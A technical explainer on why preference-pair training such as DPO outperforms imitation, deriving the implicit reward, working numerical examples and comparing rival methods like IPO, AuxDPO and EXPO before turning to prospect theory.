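# Why training on preference pairs works: implicit rewards, human-aware losses and their rivals

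## Two kinds of cross-entropy and the question to be explained

Direct preference methods train large language models on comparisons. Each training example contains a prompt, two answers, and a label showing which answer a person or another model preferred. The best known method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a replacement for a longer procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate model to score answers, then train the language model by trial and error to earn high scores. DPO trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate scorer or trial and error. It often gives better results than training the model to copy the preferred answers, though researchers still disagree about why.

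DPO is now a routine step in building a model. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, lists it with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as the usual ingredients of post-training, which developers do after a model's long initial training on general text. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI trained its open model family with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) followed the same order in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* for a 16-billion-parameter model trained on AMD chips. OpenAI offers DPO to customers through its API, and *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used that service to fine-tune GPT-4.1 mini. It is harder to say how much the leading proprietary models owe to DPO, because their makers do not publish their training methods.

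### Imitation

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and the product is the probability of the whole answer:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. A model is therefore a probability distribution over answers. The literature calls the model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, as in the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024).

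Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the policy to reproduce answers that somebody has supplied. Its loss, the number that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the supplied answer's probability:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi(y \mid x) = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is token-level cross-entropy. Cross-entropy measures how poorly predicted probabilities fit what actually occurred, and here the predictions are of the next token. With preference data, a developer can run SFT on the preferred answers and discard the others.

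### Preferences and rewards

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ (the winner) and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the loser). The judge is often not human, so the word "preference" can mislead. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down the 260,000 pairs used to train one Olmo 3 model. The winner was picked by a rule of thumb in 125,000 of them and by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in another 125,000. Any explanation of DPO that relies on human psychology must also apply to pairs like these.

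To learn from pairs, one needs a link between a choice and some underlying quality. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the difference between two rewards fixes the chance of preferring one answer to the other:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

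The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. The assumption is stronger than it looks. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) shows that if people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the formula requires them to prefer A to C about 77.8% of the time, which may not be true of real judges.

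In RLHF, developers train a reward model to supply these scores by minimising

$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

This too is cross-entropy, but the thing to predict is now a binary label, namely which of the two answers the judge picked. The language model then enters a second stage of training, which looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

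The first term is the average reward of answers the policy generates. In the second, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy after SFT. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of $\log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

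DPO aims at the same objective but trains no reward model. In the reward model's loss it puts, where $r$ stood, a quantity computed from the policy itself, a substitution that follows from the form of the objective's best solution. That quantity is the implicit reward, $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$, and the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

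The difference inside the outer brackets is the reward margin. Training with this loss is usually offline, meaning the answers are fixed in advance and the policy generates no new ones.

SFT and DPO both minimise a cross-entropy, so the term can be confusing. Rafailov and colleagues describe the DPO loss as a "simple binary cross entropy objective". A year later, in *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) set out to explain the success of DPO and similar methods "over crossentropy minimization", by which they mean imitation. Their introduction compares RLHF and DPO with SFT alone, and they later use "cross-entropy" for the loss of a variant of SFT.

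### One pair with numbers

An invented example shows how differently the two losses behave. The prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?", the chosen answer is "It's Canberra" and the rejected answer is "It's Sydney". We treat "It's" and each city as a single token. The starting model gives "It's" a probability of 0.5. After "It's", it gives "Canberra" 0.2 and "Sydney" 0.4. The chosen answer has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and the rejected one 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The remaining 0.70 is spread over all other answers.

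The imitation loss on this pair is −log 0.5 − log 0.2 = 0.693 + 1.609 = 2.303 (natural logarithms). In DPO, the starting model is also the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero, the margin is zero, and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. Every pair starts at this loss, whatever probabilities the model initially assigns to the two answers. The table shows three ways training might change the model, with $\beta$ = 1 to simplify the arithmetic.

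| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Imitation loss | Reward margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.303 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Both answers up by half | 0.15 | 0.30 | 1.897 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Only Sydney down, by a quarter | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.303 | 0.288 | 0.560 |
| Both down, Sydney much further | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2.996 | 1.609 | 0.182 |

If the model only becomes more likely to name a city, both answers become more probable, the imitation loss falls, and the DPO loss does not change. If the model only becomes less likely to say Sydney, the imitation loss does not change and the DPO loss falls. In the last row, the correct answer is half as likely as at the start, yet the DPO loss is the lowest in the table because the wrong answer's probability has fallen by a larger factor. This can happen in practice. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*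 (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) cites several reports of DPO lowering the probability of chosen and rejected answers together.

### Three measures of success

The same table helps to separate three measures that researchers use to judge preference training.

Win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a comparison answer, which may come from another model, from the same model before training, or from a person. Zhang and Ranganath prove that, allowing for a rescaling of the preference probabilities, win rate is the only measure that accounts for both what judges prefer and how often the model produces each answer. The judge is a weak point, since human judges are expensive and most studies use a language model instead. Rafailov and colleagues checked GPT-4 against people on summaries and found that it agreed with them about as often as they agreed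 with one another, roughly two times in three on the closest comparison. But GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did until the researchers also asked it which summary was more concise.

Ranking accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the policy gives the chosen answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Reward accuracy is the share in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward. The third row of the table is correct by reward accuracy but incorrect by ranking accuracy. Sydney has become less likely relative to the reference model, so the implicit rewards are in the right order, but it is still the likelier answer because the reference model favoured it two to one. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more practical, since users receive text sampled from the policy and not from its ratio to a reference model. However,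 each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by another number below one, so long answers tend to have lower probabilities than short ones. Chosen answers tend to be long, which tends to lower ranking accuracy.

Both accuracies can also diverge from win rate, because they are measured on fixed answers that the model may rarely write. The model in the last row ranks the pair correctly by both measures, but 93% of the time it writes something else, of unknown quality. Zhang and Ranganath give this as one reason why a lower DPO loss need not bring a higher win rate. They add that using fresh answers from the current policy would not fully solve the problem, because even then the DPO loss is not equivalent to a win rate. When Chen and colleagues tracked a 2.8-billion-parameter model through DPO training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. As the model moved further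 from its reference, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell.

### What imitation lacks

The clearest evidence that the second loss adds something comes from experiments that give both losses the same pairs. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) took a public preference dataset and removed every answer written by a model at least about as strong as the ones they meant to train. Even the remaining chosen answers were poor by the standards of the model being trained. SFT on those chosen answers lowered the average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5. For a related 3-billion-parameter model, SFT lowered the score from 57.8 to 54.0 and DPO raised it to 59.0.

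A toy experiment in the same paper illustrates the mechanism. The smaller Llama model initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After SFT on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4, as expected from imitation. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. With the labels reversed it wrote 1.1, and with three headings in both answers it wrote 6.1, almost no change. DPO moved the model in the preferred direction, towards more headings, far beyond any example in the data. This extrapolation is useful when the preference is for correct mathematics, but less useful when it is for a formatting feature such as bold headings.

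The effect also holds at full scale. The Olmo 3 developers found that further training their model to imitate reasoning traces from another model, Qwen3 32B, made it worse. They then paired such traces with deliberately weaker answers and trained with DPO. In their 32-billion-parameter model, the DPO stage raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, from 75.8 to 81.9 and on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition from 66.2 to 70.7. But the score on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, fell from 83.9 to 80.6.

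Theory also puts a ceiling on imitation. Zhang and Ranganath consider a model that writes both answers in each pair and then learns to copy the chosen ones perfectly. Its win rate against its former self is

$$0.5 + 2\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_y(\text{average chance that } y \text{ wins})\big]$$

where the average chance is over opponents that the old model writes. Take a model that gives answer A half the time and answer B half the time, with judges who always prefer A. Against a random opponent A wins 75% of the time and B 25% (counting identical answers as a coin toss), so the variance is 1/16 and the new win rate 62.5%. The reason is simple enough. When the old model writes B twice, B is the chosen answer, and the copy learns that as well; it ends up giving A only three times in four. A model that always gave A would win 75%. The theorem does not cover Geng and colleagues' result,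 though, since it never predicts a loss. There imitation did harm because the chosen answers came from weaker models.

Imitation ignores the rejected answer, which carries information. Hardly anyone disputes this, but researchers disagree about what the second loss does with that information, and there are four main explanations. Rafailov and colleagues hold that the loss contains a hidden reward function, so that fitting the preferences and finding the best policy for them become a single step. Ethayarajh and colleagues hold that part of the success comes from the shape of the loss, which reproduces human biases in weighing gains and losses that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in their prospect theory. A simpler explanation is that the loss acts as a classifier that pushes good and bad answers apart, with no need for rewards or psychology. The data may also explain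 part of the success, especially whether the answers come from the model being trained or from somewhere else. These explanations overlap, since fitting a Bradley-Terry reward is already a kind of binary classification, and an experiment that supports one seldom rules out the others.

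## How DPO's loss contains a reward

Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on a known solution to the second stage of RLHF, a formula that gives the policy that best meets the KL-penalised objective for any reward function. Running the formula backwards gives the reward for which a given policy would be the best. DPO fits a reward written in this form to the preference data, which trains the policy at the same time.

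### The derivation

Take a single prompt $x$. The objective is to choose a policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimisation. With the reward moved inside the logarithm, the quantity to minimise is

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

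This is nearly a KL divergence, but the terms in the denominator do not add up to one over all answers, so they are not a probability distribution. Dividing them by their sum, which is called the partition function, fixes that:

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when its two distributions are identical. So the best policy is $\pi^*$, a result known before DPO. This policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one.

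Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{94}$ answers of just 20 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues avoid the sum by taking logarithms and solving for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The partition function is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels:

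$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The right-hand side contains only probabilities that a language model can calculate. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained and fitting it to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss. The same cancellation works when judges rank more than two answers.

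In the Canberra example, the reference model gives "It's Canberra" a probability of 0.10, "It's Sydney" 0.20 and everything else 0.70. Let the reward be 1 for Canberra and 0 for all other answers, with $\beta$ = 1. Multiplying 0.10 by $e$ gives 0.272, the sum $Z$ is 1.172, and the best policy gives Canberra 0.232 and Sydney 0.171. Working backwards from these probabilities gives implicit rewards of log(0.232/0.10), about 0.84, for Canberra and log(0.171/0.20), about −0.16, for Sydney. Both are lower than the original rewards by $\log Z$, about 0.16, so the difference between them is still 1.

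### Rewards that differ by a prompt-specific term

Rafailov and colleagues prove that shifts like this one of 0.16 are harmless. They call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by a term $f(x)$ that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, since the term cancels in every comparison, and they have the same best policy, since the term also cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Preference data therefore cannot distinguish equivalent rewards, but a developer who only wants the policy does not need to.

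The main theorem in "Direct Preference Optimization" is that each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member of the form $\beta \log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$, the one whose partition function equals one. Restricting the reward to this form therefore excludes no class of rewards, provided that the reference model gives every answer some probability and that the policy can be any distribution. Later critics focus on the second condition. Under the theorem, the implicit reward's zero point also varies from prompt to prompt, so a score of 2 on one question and 1 on another does not mean that the first answer is better.

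The DPO paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". If the reward is defined as a log-ratio, this is true of every language model, since even one trained only to imitate has a log-ratio to its starting point. DPO differs in that its loss fits the log-ratio to judges' choices.

### The gradient and its weight

Training changes the model's parameters $\theta$ in small steps against the gradient of the loss. For one pair, the gradient is

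$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

The term in square brackets gives the direction of the step, which raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ in front weights the step by the probability that the implicit reward currently assigns to the wrong choice. At the start of training, this weight is 0.5 for every pair. A pair with a margin of 3, which the implicit reward already orders correctly and confidently, has weight 0.05, and a pair with a margin of −3 has weight 0.95. The imitation gradient raises the chosen answer's log-probability with the same weight on every example.

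The reference model enters the gradient only through this weight. Without the weight, the update doesn't depend on how far the policy has moved, and training can keep pushing down a rejected answer's log-probability without limit. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with a baseline called unlikelihood, which only raises the log-probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones. On summaries of Reddit posts, it produced degenerate text, and one printed sample consists almost entirely of the word "when". They judged the output too poor to include in the summarisation and dialogue comparisons, so those comparisons give no win rates for unlikelihood.

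This is good evidence that something must slow the push on the rejected answer, but weaker evidence for the reward interpretation, because any loss that levels off once a pair is well separated would also slow it.

### The experiments of 2023

The original experiments used models of at most 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled experiment, GPT-2-large was trained to continue film reviews in a positive tone from their opening words. The researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and a sentiment classifier labelled all six pairs. The classifier served as the true reward, so they could measure the reward each method achieved for a given KL divergence from the reference model. Across 22 training runs with different settings, DPO achieved the most reward at every level of divergence. It even beat PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, when PPO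 was trained on the classifier's scores instead of a learned reward.

The summarisation experiment started from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that others had already fine-tuned on human-written summaries of Reddit posts, and trained it on human preferences between summaries. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with the human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of the comparisons and PPO 57%, each at its best sampling temperature (a setting for how random the output is). Further fine-tuning on the preferred summaries alone did not significantly improve the starting model. When people compared DPO and PPO summaries directly, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons against the reference summaries and PPO 26%.

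For dialogue, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was fine-tuned on the chosen answers from Anthropic's set of 170,000 conversations, then trained with DPO on the same data. DPO was the only computationally efficient method tested whose answers beat the dataset's chosen answers, as judged by GPT-4. It roughly matched a method that uses much more compute by sampling 128 answers and keeping the one a reward model scores highest.

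Plain imitation's failure on summaries is unsurprising if the preferred examples come from a model much like the one being trained, because copying them mostly teaches the model what it already does. DPO's win over PPO with true rewards is harder to interpret. The two methods have the same ideal solution, so the gap must come from how close each algorithm got to it rather than from a better objective, and PPO is notoriously hard to tune.

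### A falling loss with the wrong answer still ahead

The default $\beta$ in these experiments was 0.1 (0.5 for the summaries). At that value, the loss can fall noticeably while the policy still favours the rejected answer. Suppose that training raises the chosen answer's log-probability from −50 to −48 and lowers the rejected answer's from −45 to −47. The log-ratios are +2 and −2, the implicit rewards 0.2 and −0.2, and the margin 0.4. The loss falls from 0.693 to

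$$-\log \sigma(0.4) = \log(1 + e^{-0.4}) \approx 0.513$$

The pair now counts as correct under reward accuracy. But the rejected answer's log-probability, −47, is still higher than the chosen answer's, −48, so the policy is $e^1$, or 2.7, times as likely to write the rejected answer. At the start it was $e^5$, or 148, times as likely. The chosen answer becomes the more likely one only when the margin passes 0.5. Trained models often still rank the rejected answer as more likely.

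How far should the margin go? That depends on how divided the judges are. Suppose a share $p$ of them prefer answer A to answer B. The expected loss at margin $m$ is

$$-p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-m)$$

Its derivative is $\sigma(m) - p$, so the minimum lies where $\sigma(m) = p$, that is, where $m = \log[p/(1-p)]$. Writing $m$ out in terms of the policy and the reference model gives

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

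The policy's odds are the reference odds times a factor that grows very quickly as $\beta$ shrinks:

| Share preferring A | Factor at β = 1 | Factor at β = 0.5 | Factor at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 2.25 | 58 |
| 90% | 9 | 81 | 3.5 billion |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | infinite |

With $\beta$ = 0.1, a 60 to 40 majority for A multiplies the reference model's odds of writing A rather than the other answer by about 58. If the reference model was equally likely to write either answer, the best policy picks A about 98% of the time when it writes one of the two. That may suit a developer who wants the most popular answer, but it will not suit one who wants the model's answers to reflect the spread of opinion. Switching to PPO would not help, because the RLHF objective has the same optimum.

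### Nearly unanimous judges

The derivation explains why a loss for classifying pairs can replace reinforcement learning. With unlimited data and a choice among all possible policies, both methods have the same best policy. The derivation does not explain how a real network behaves during training or whether it can reach that policy.

The table's last row was the first target of criticism. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) pointed out that if A always beats B, the best policy never writes B, however large $\beta$ is, so the penalty for leaving the reference model stops working. They first posted the paper in October 2023, five months after DPO.

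Labels for a pair are also often unanimous even though people disagree about it. If 80% of judges prefer A and only three are asked, all three will choose A about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Many datasets have only one label per pair, so the observed preference is always 100%. In those cases, only early stopping or what the model learns from similar pairs can keep the margin finite.

RLHF has the same flaw in theory. Azar and colleagues suggest that the flaw matters less in practice because RLHF trains a separate reward model. Fitting unanimous pairs perfectly would take infinite rewards, but developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits and the policy stays close to the reference model. DPO is simpler because it skips the reward model, but this also removes the safeguard. This is a plausible explanation for a difference that should not exist according to the derivation, though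 Azar and colleagues did not test it on language models.

They trace the flaw to a choice of scale. RLHF and DPO both in effect maximise the log-odds of being preferred, and log-odds have no upper limit. Going from 99% to 99.9% counts for as much as going from 50% to 91%. Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), maximises the plain probability of being preferred, with the same KL penalty. Its loss on a pair is

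$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The logarithm times $\beta$ is DPO's reward margin, so IPO's target is a margin of exactly 0.5 on every pair, and it penalises overshooting. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that a uniform target pushes too hard on pairs that are nearly tied and too little on pairs with a clear winner. When judges split 60 to 40 and $\beta$ = 0.1, IPO's optimum multiplies the reference odds by $e$, or 2.7, while DPO's multiplies them by 58.

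The tests in the paper are tiny. In one, a policy chooses among three actions, and the data contain one comparison of each pair: A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had converged on always choosing A at every penalty strength, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when the penalty was strong. This confirms the mathematics, but unlike a language model, a table of three probabilities has no similar pairs to learn from.

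In DPO's favour, Azar and colleagues also prove that the best policies for DPO and RLHF are the same even if people's preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, as long as the reward model's loss has a finite minimum. Both then fit the same wrong reward, so cyclical or otherwise inconsistent preferences don't by themselves make the two methods diverge.

### Answers that nobody compared

In RLHF, the KL penalty is an average over answers that the policy itself writes, so it penalizes drift in any direction. The DPO loss uses only the probabilities that the policy gives to the two answers in each pair. As *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes, both DPO and IPO control the ratio between those two probabilities but not their individual values. In the Canberra example, a policy that gives Canberra 0.05 and Sydney 0.02 has the same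 DPO loss as one that gives them 0.50 and 0.20, even though the first writes something else 93% of the time and the second 30%.

For IPO, Azar and colleagues prove that the best policy is unique if the comparisons are drawn from all the answers the reference model can write. They also show that with three possible answers and comparisons between only two of them, infinitely many policies minimise the loss, differing in how much probability they give the third. No real dataset comes close to covering every answer. Which minimum a trained model reaches depends on its architecture, starting point and optimiser, none of which the derivation covers.

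### Models that cannot represent every policy

The proof that the implicit reward can represent any reward assumes that the policy can represent any probability distribution over answers. A language model can't do this, because there are far more possible answers than its billions of parameters, and changing the probability of one answer changes others. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that when the policy can't express the true reward, DPO finds the closest reward that the policy can express. Which reward is closest depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data.

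In one example, three answers, A, B and C, have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it cannot make A more likely without making B less likely. All three start out equally likely, and nearly all comparisons are between A and C. Judges prefer A, so DPO raises $\theta$ to fit them. With $\beta$ = 1, $\theta$ ends up at about 1. A rises from 33% to 67%, and B, the best answer, drops from 33% to 9%. The average reward falls from 2 to 1.85, even though the labels are accurate and unlimited and the optimisation is perfect. If most comparisons had been between A and B, the same loss would have lowered $\theta$ and raised the average reward. RLHF with an accurate reward model would have raised the average reward whichever pairs the data contained.

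Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an extra adjustable number to the implicit reward of each answer in the training data. A penalty restricts these numbers to changes in the reward that do not affect the RLHF solution. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The model's accuracy was 25.4% before this training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The gain is large, but it does not prove the diagnosis, because extra numbers attached to individual answers could also compensate for mislabelled pairs, and nobody has measured how far an 8-billion-parameter model is from being able to represent the rewards behind such data.

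A limited policy is only half of the comparison, because reward models have limits too. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the two methods in all four combinations, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation:

| Policy can express the best policy | Reward model can express the true reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | DPO and RLHF are equal |
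| No | Yes | RLHF is as good or better |
| Yes | No | DPO is as good or better |
| No | No | Either can win; equal if both can express the same rewards |

They checked the pattern with GPT-2-large, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward and a version of DPO that trains on fresh answers. RLHF did better when they froze the first half of the policy's layers, and DPO did better when they instead trained only the last block and output layer of RLHF's reward model.

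Shi and colleagues find that DPO has a further disadvantage when data are limited, as they are in practice. A reward model has to score only finished answers, but a policy chooses token by token, so at each token it must reflect how good the possible continuations are, which depends on the reference model as well as the reward. A simple reward can therefore require a complicated policy. In their two-token example, the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the error of a well-designed reward model shrinks like $k \log d / n$ and that of DPO like $d/n$. If 10 of 1,000 features are relevant, the numerators are about 69 and 1,000, ignoring constants. In experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 training pairs, the explicit reward model's advantage over DPO's implicit reward grew as the number of pairs fell.

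Shi and colleagues also suggest that DPO beat PPO on film reviews in the 2023 experiment because the reward model was small and trained for only three epochs. That may explain the runs with a learned reward, but it cannot explain why DPO also won when PPO had the classifier's true scores.

### Disputes over the objective itself

Some recent criticism of the equivalence is really criticism of the objective that the two methods share. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the derivation hides an assumption, namely that the best RLHF policy gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. This holds only if

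$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} > -\frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

In the example with log-probabilities of −50 and −45, the left side is −5. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the chosen answer's reward must therefore exceed the rejected answer's by more than 0.5 for the chosen answer to become more likely. A gap of 0.5 corresponds to 62% of judges preferring the chosen answer. If only 60% prefer it, the optimal policy multiplies its odds against the rejected answer, initially 1 to 148, by 58, and the rejected answer remains more likely.

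Yang and colleagues show that a poor reference model can leave both DPO and RLHF favouring the rejected answer. They also conclude that the two methods pursue different objectives in such cases, but the algebra does not support this. The derivation's central substitution holds whichever answer the best policy favours, and they concede that the RLHF optimum also favours the rejected answer here.

They also warn that DPO's gradient fades as the policy approaches the correct order, so training can stall. How serious this is depends on $\beta$. In the same example, with $\beta$ = 0.1, the order reverses at a margin of 0.5, where the gradient's weight has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.38. With $\beta$ = 1, it reverses at a margin of 5, where the weight is 0.007 and stalling is a serious concern. Their method, Constrained Preference Optimization, adds a constraint favouring the correct order to the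 RLHF objective.

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that DPO can make a policy worse where the reference model is already good. Suppose the reference model writes responses A and B in the ratio 60 to 40, exactly matching the judges' preferences. At $\beta$ = 0.1, the DPO optimum multiplies those odds by 58, to about 87 to 1, while the IPO optimum raises them to about 4 to 1. For a broad family of losses that includes both, Hu and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, training that improves the policy on prompts where the reference model was poor must make the policy worse on prompts where the reference model was ideal. This happens because the same penalty strength applies to every prompt.

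They also ask what happens as $\beta$ varies. Ideally, a high value would give the reference model and a low one a policy that matches human preferences, with a gradual transition between the two. The formula for split opinion shows that a very high $\beta$ does give the reference model, but as $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy approaches one that always produces the majority's favourite. This is correct if the goal is the highest reward, but wrong if the goal is to preserve the variety of human preferences.

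Hu and colleagues want the policy's responses to stay varied. Their method, EXPO, drops the implicit reward and uses a loss that directly specifies what the policy should match and how close it should stay to the reference model. They report higher win rates than DPO and its variants on real preference data. Yun, Kim and colleagues, in *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, share the objection that RLHF and DPO reward deterministic policies. They treat preference pairs as indirect evidence about a target language model and estimate that model explicitly. The best of their three methods matched or beat both RLHF and DPO across several tasks and models. If these results hold up, a log-ratio reward is only one way to learn from preference pairs, and Rafailov and colleagues' derivation can't fully explain why such training beats imitation.

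## What makes a loss human-aware

In Rafailov and colleagues' derivation, the logistic function in the DPO loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, and its exact shape has no other role. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the shape itself matters. They think DPO and PPO beat imitation partly because both pass the model's rewards through a curve that resembles the one prospect theory uses to describe how people feel about winning and losing money.

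### Gains and losses of money

In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) attached value to gains and losses, whereas earlier theories of choice held that people value a gamble by the wealth it would leave them with. Their evidence came from hypothetical choices. A typical question asked students and university staff to choose between a 50% chance of 1,000 Israeli pounds and a certain 450, at a time when the median family took home about 3,000 a month.

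A gain or loss needs a baseline, which the theory calls the reference point. Often it is what the person has now. Moving away from it in either direction, people show diminishing sensitivity: the step from $10 to $20 feels bigger than the step from $110 to $120. They also show loss aversion, meaning that a loss hurts more than a gain of the same size pleases. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, expressed all this in a formula. If an outcome $z$ lies at a distance $d = z - z_0$ from the reference point $z_0$, its felt value is

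$$v = d^{\,\alpha} \;\text{ for a gain}, \qquad v = -\lambda\,|d|^{\,\alpha} \;\text{ for a loss}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ bends the curve and $\lambda$ makes it steeper for losses. The median values in their experiments were $\alpha$ = 0.88 and $\lambda$ = 2.25, though individuals varied. With these values, a person would risk losing $100 on a coin toss only if winning paid at least $251.

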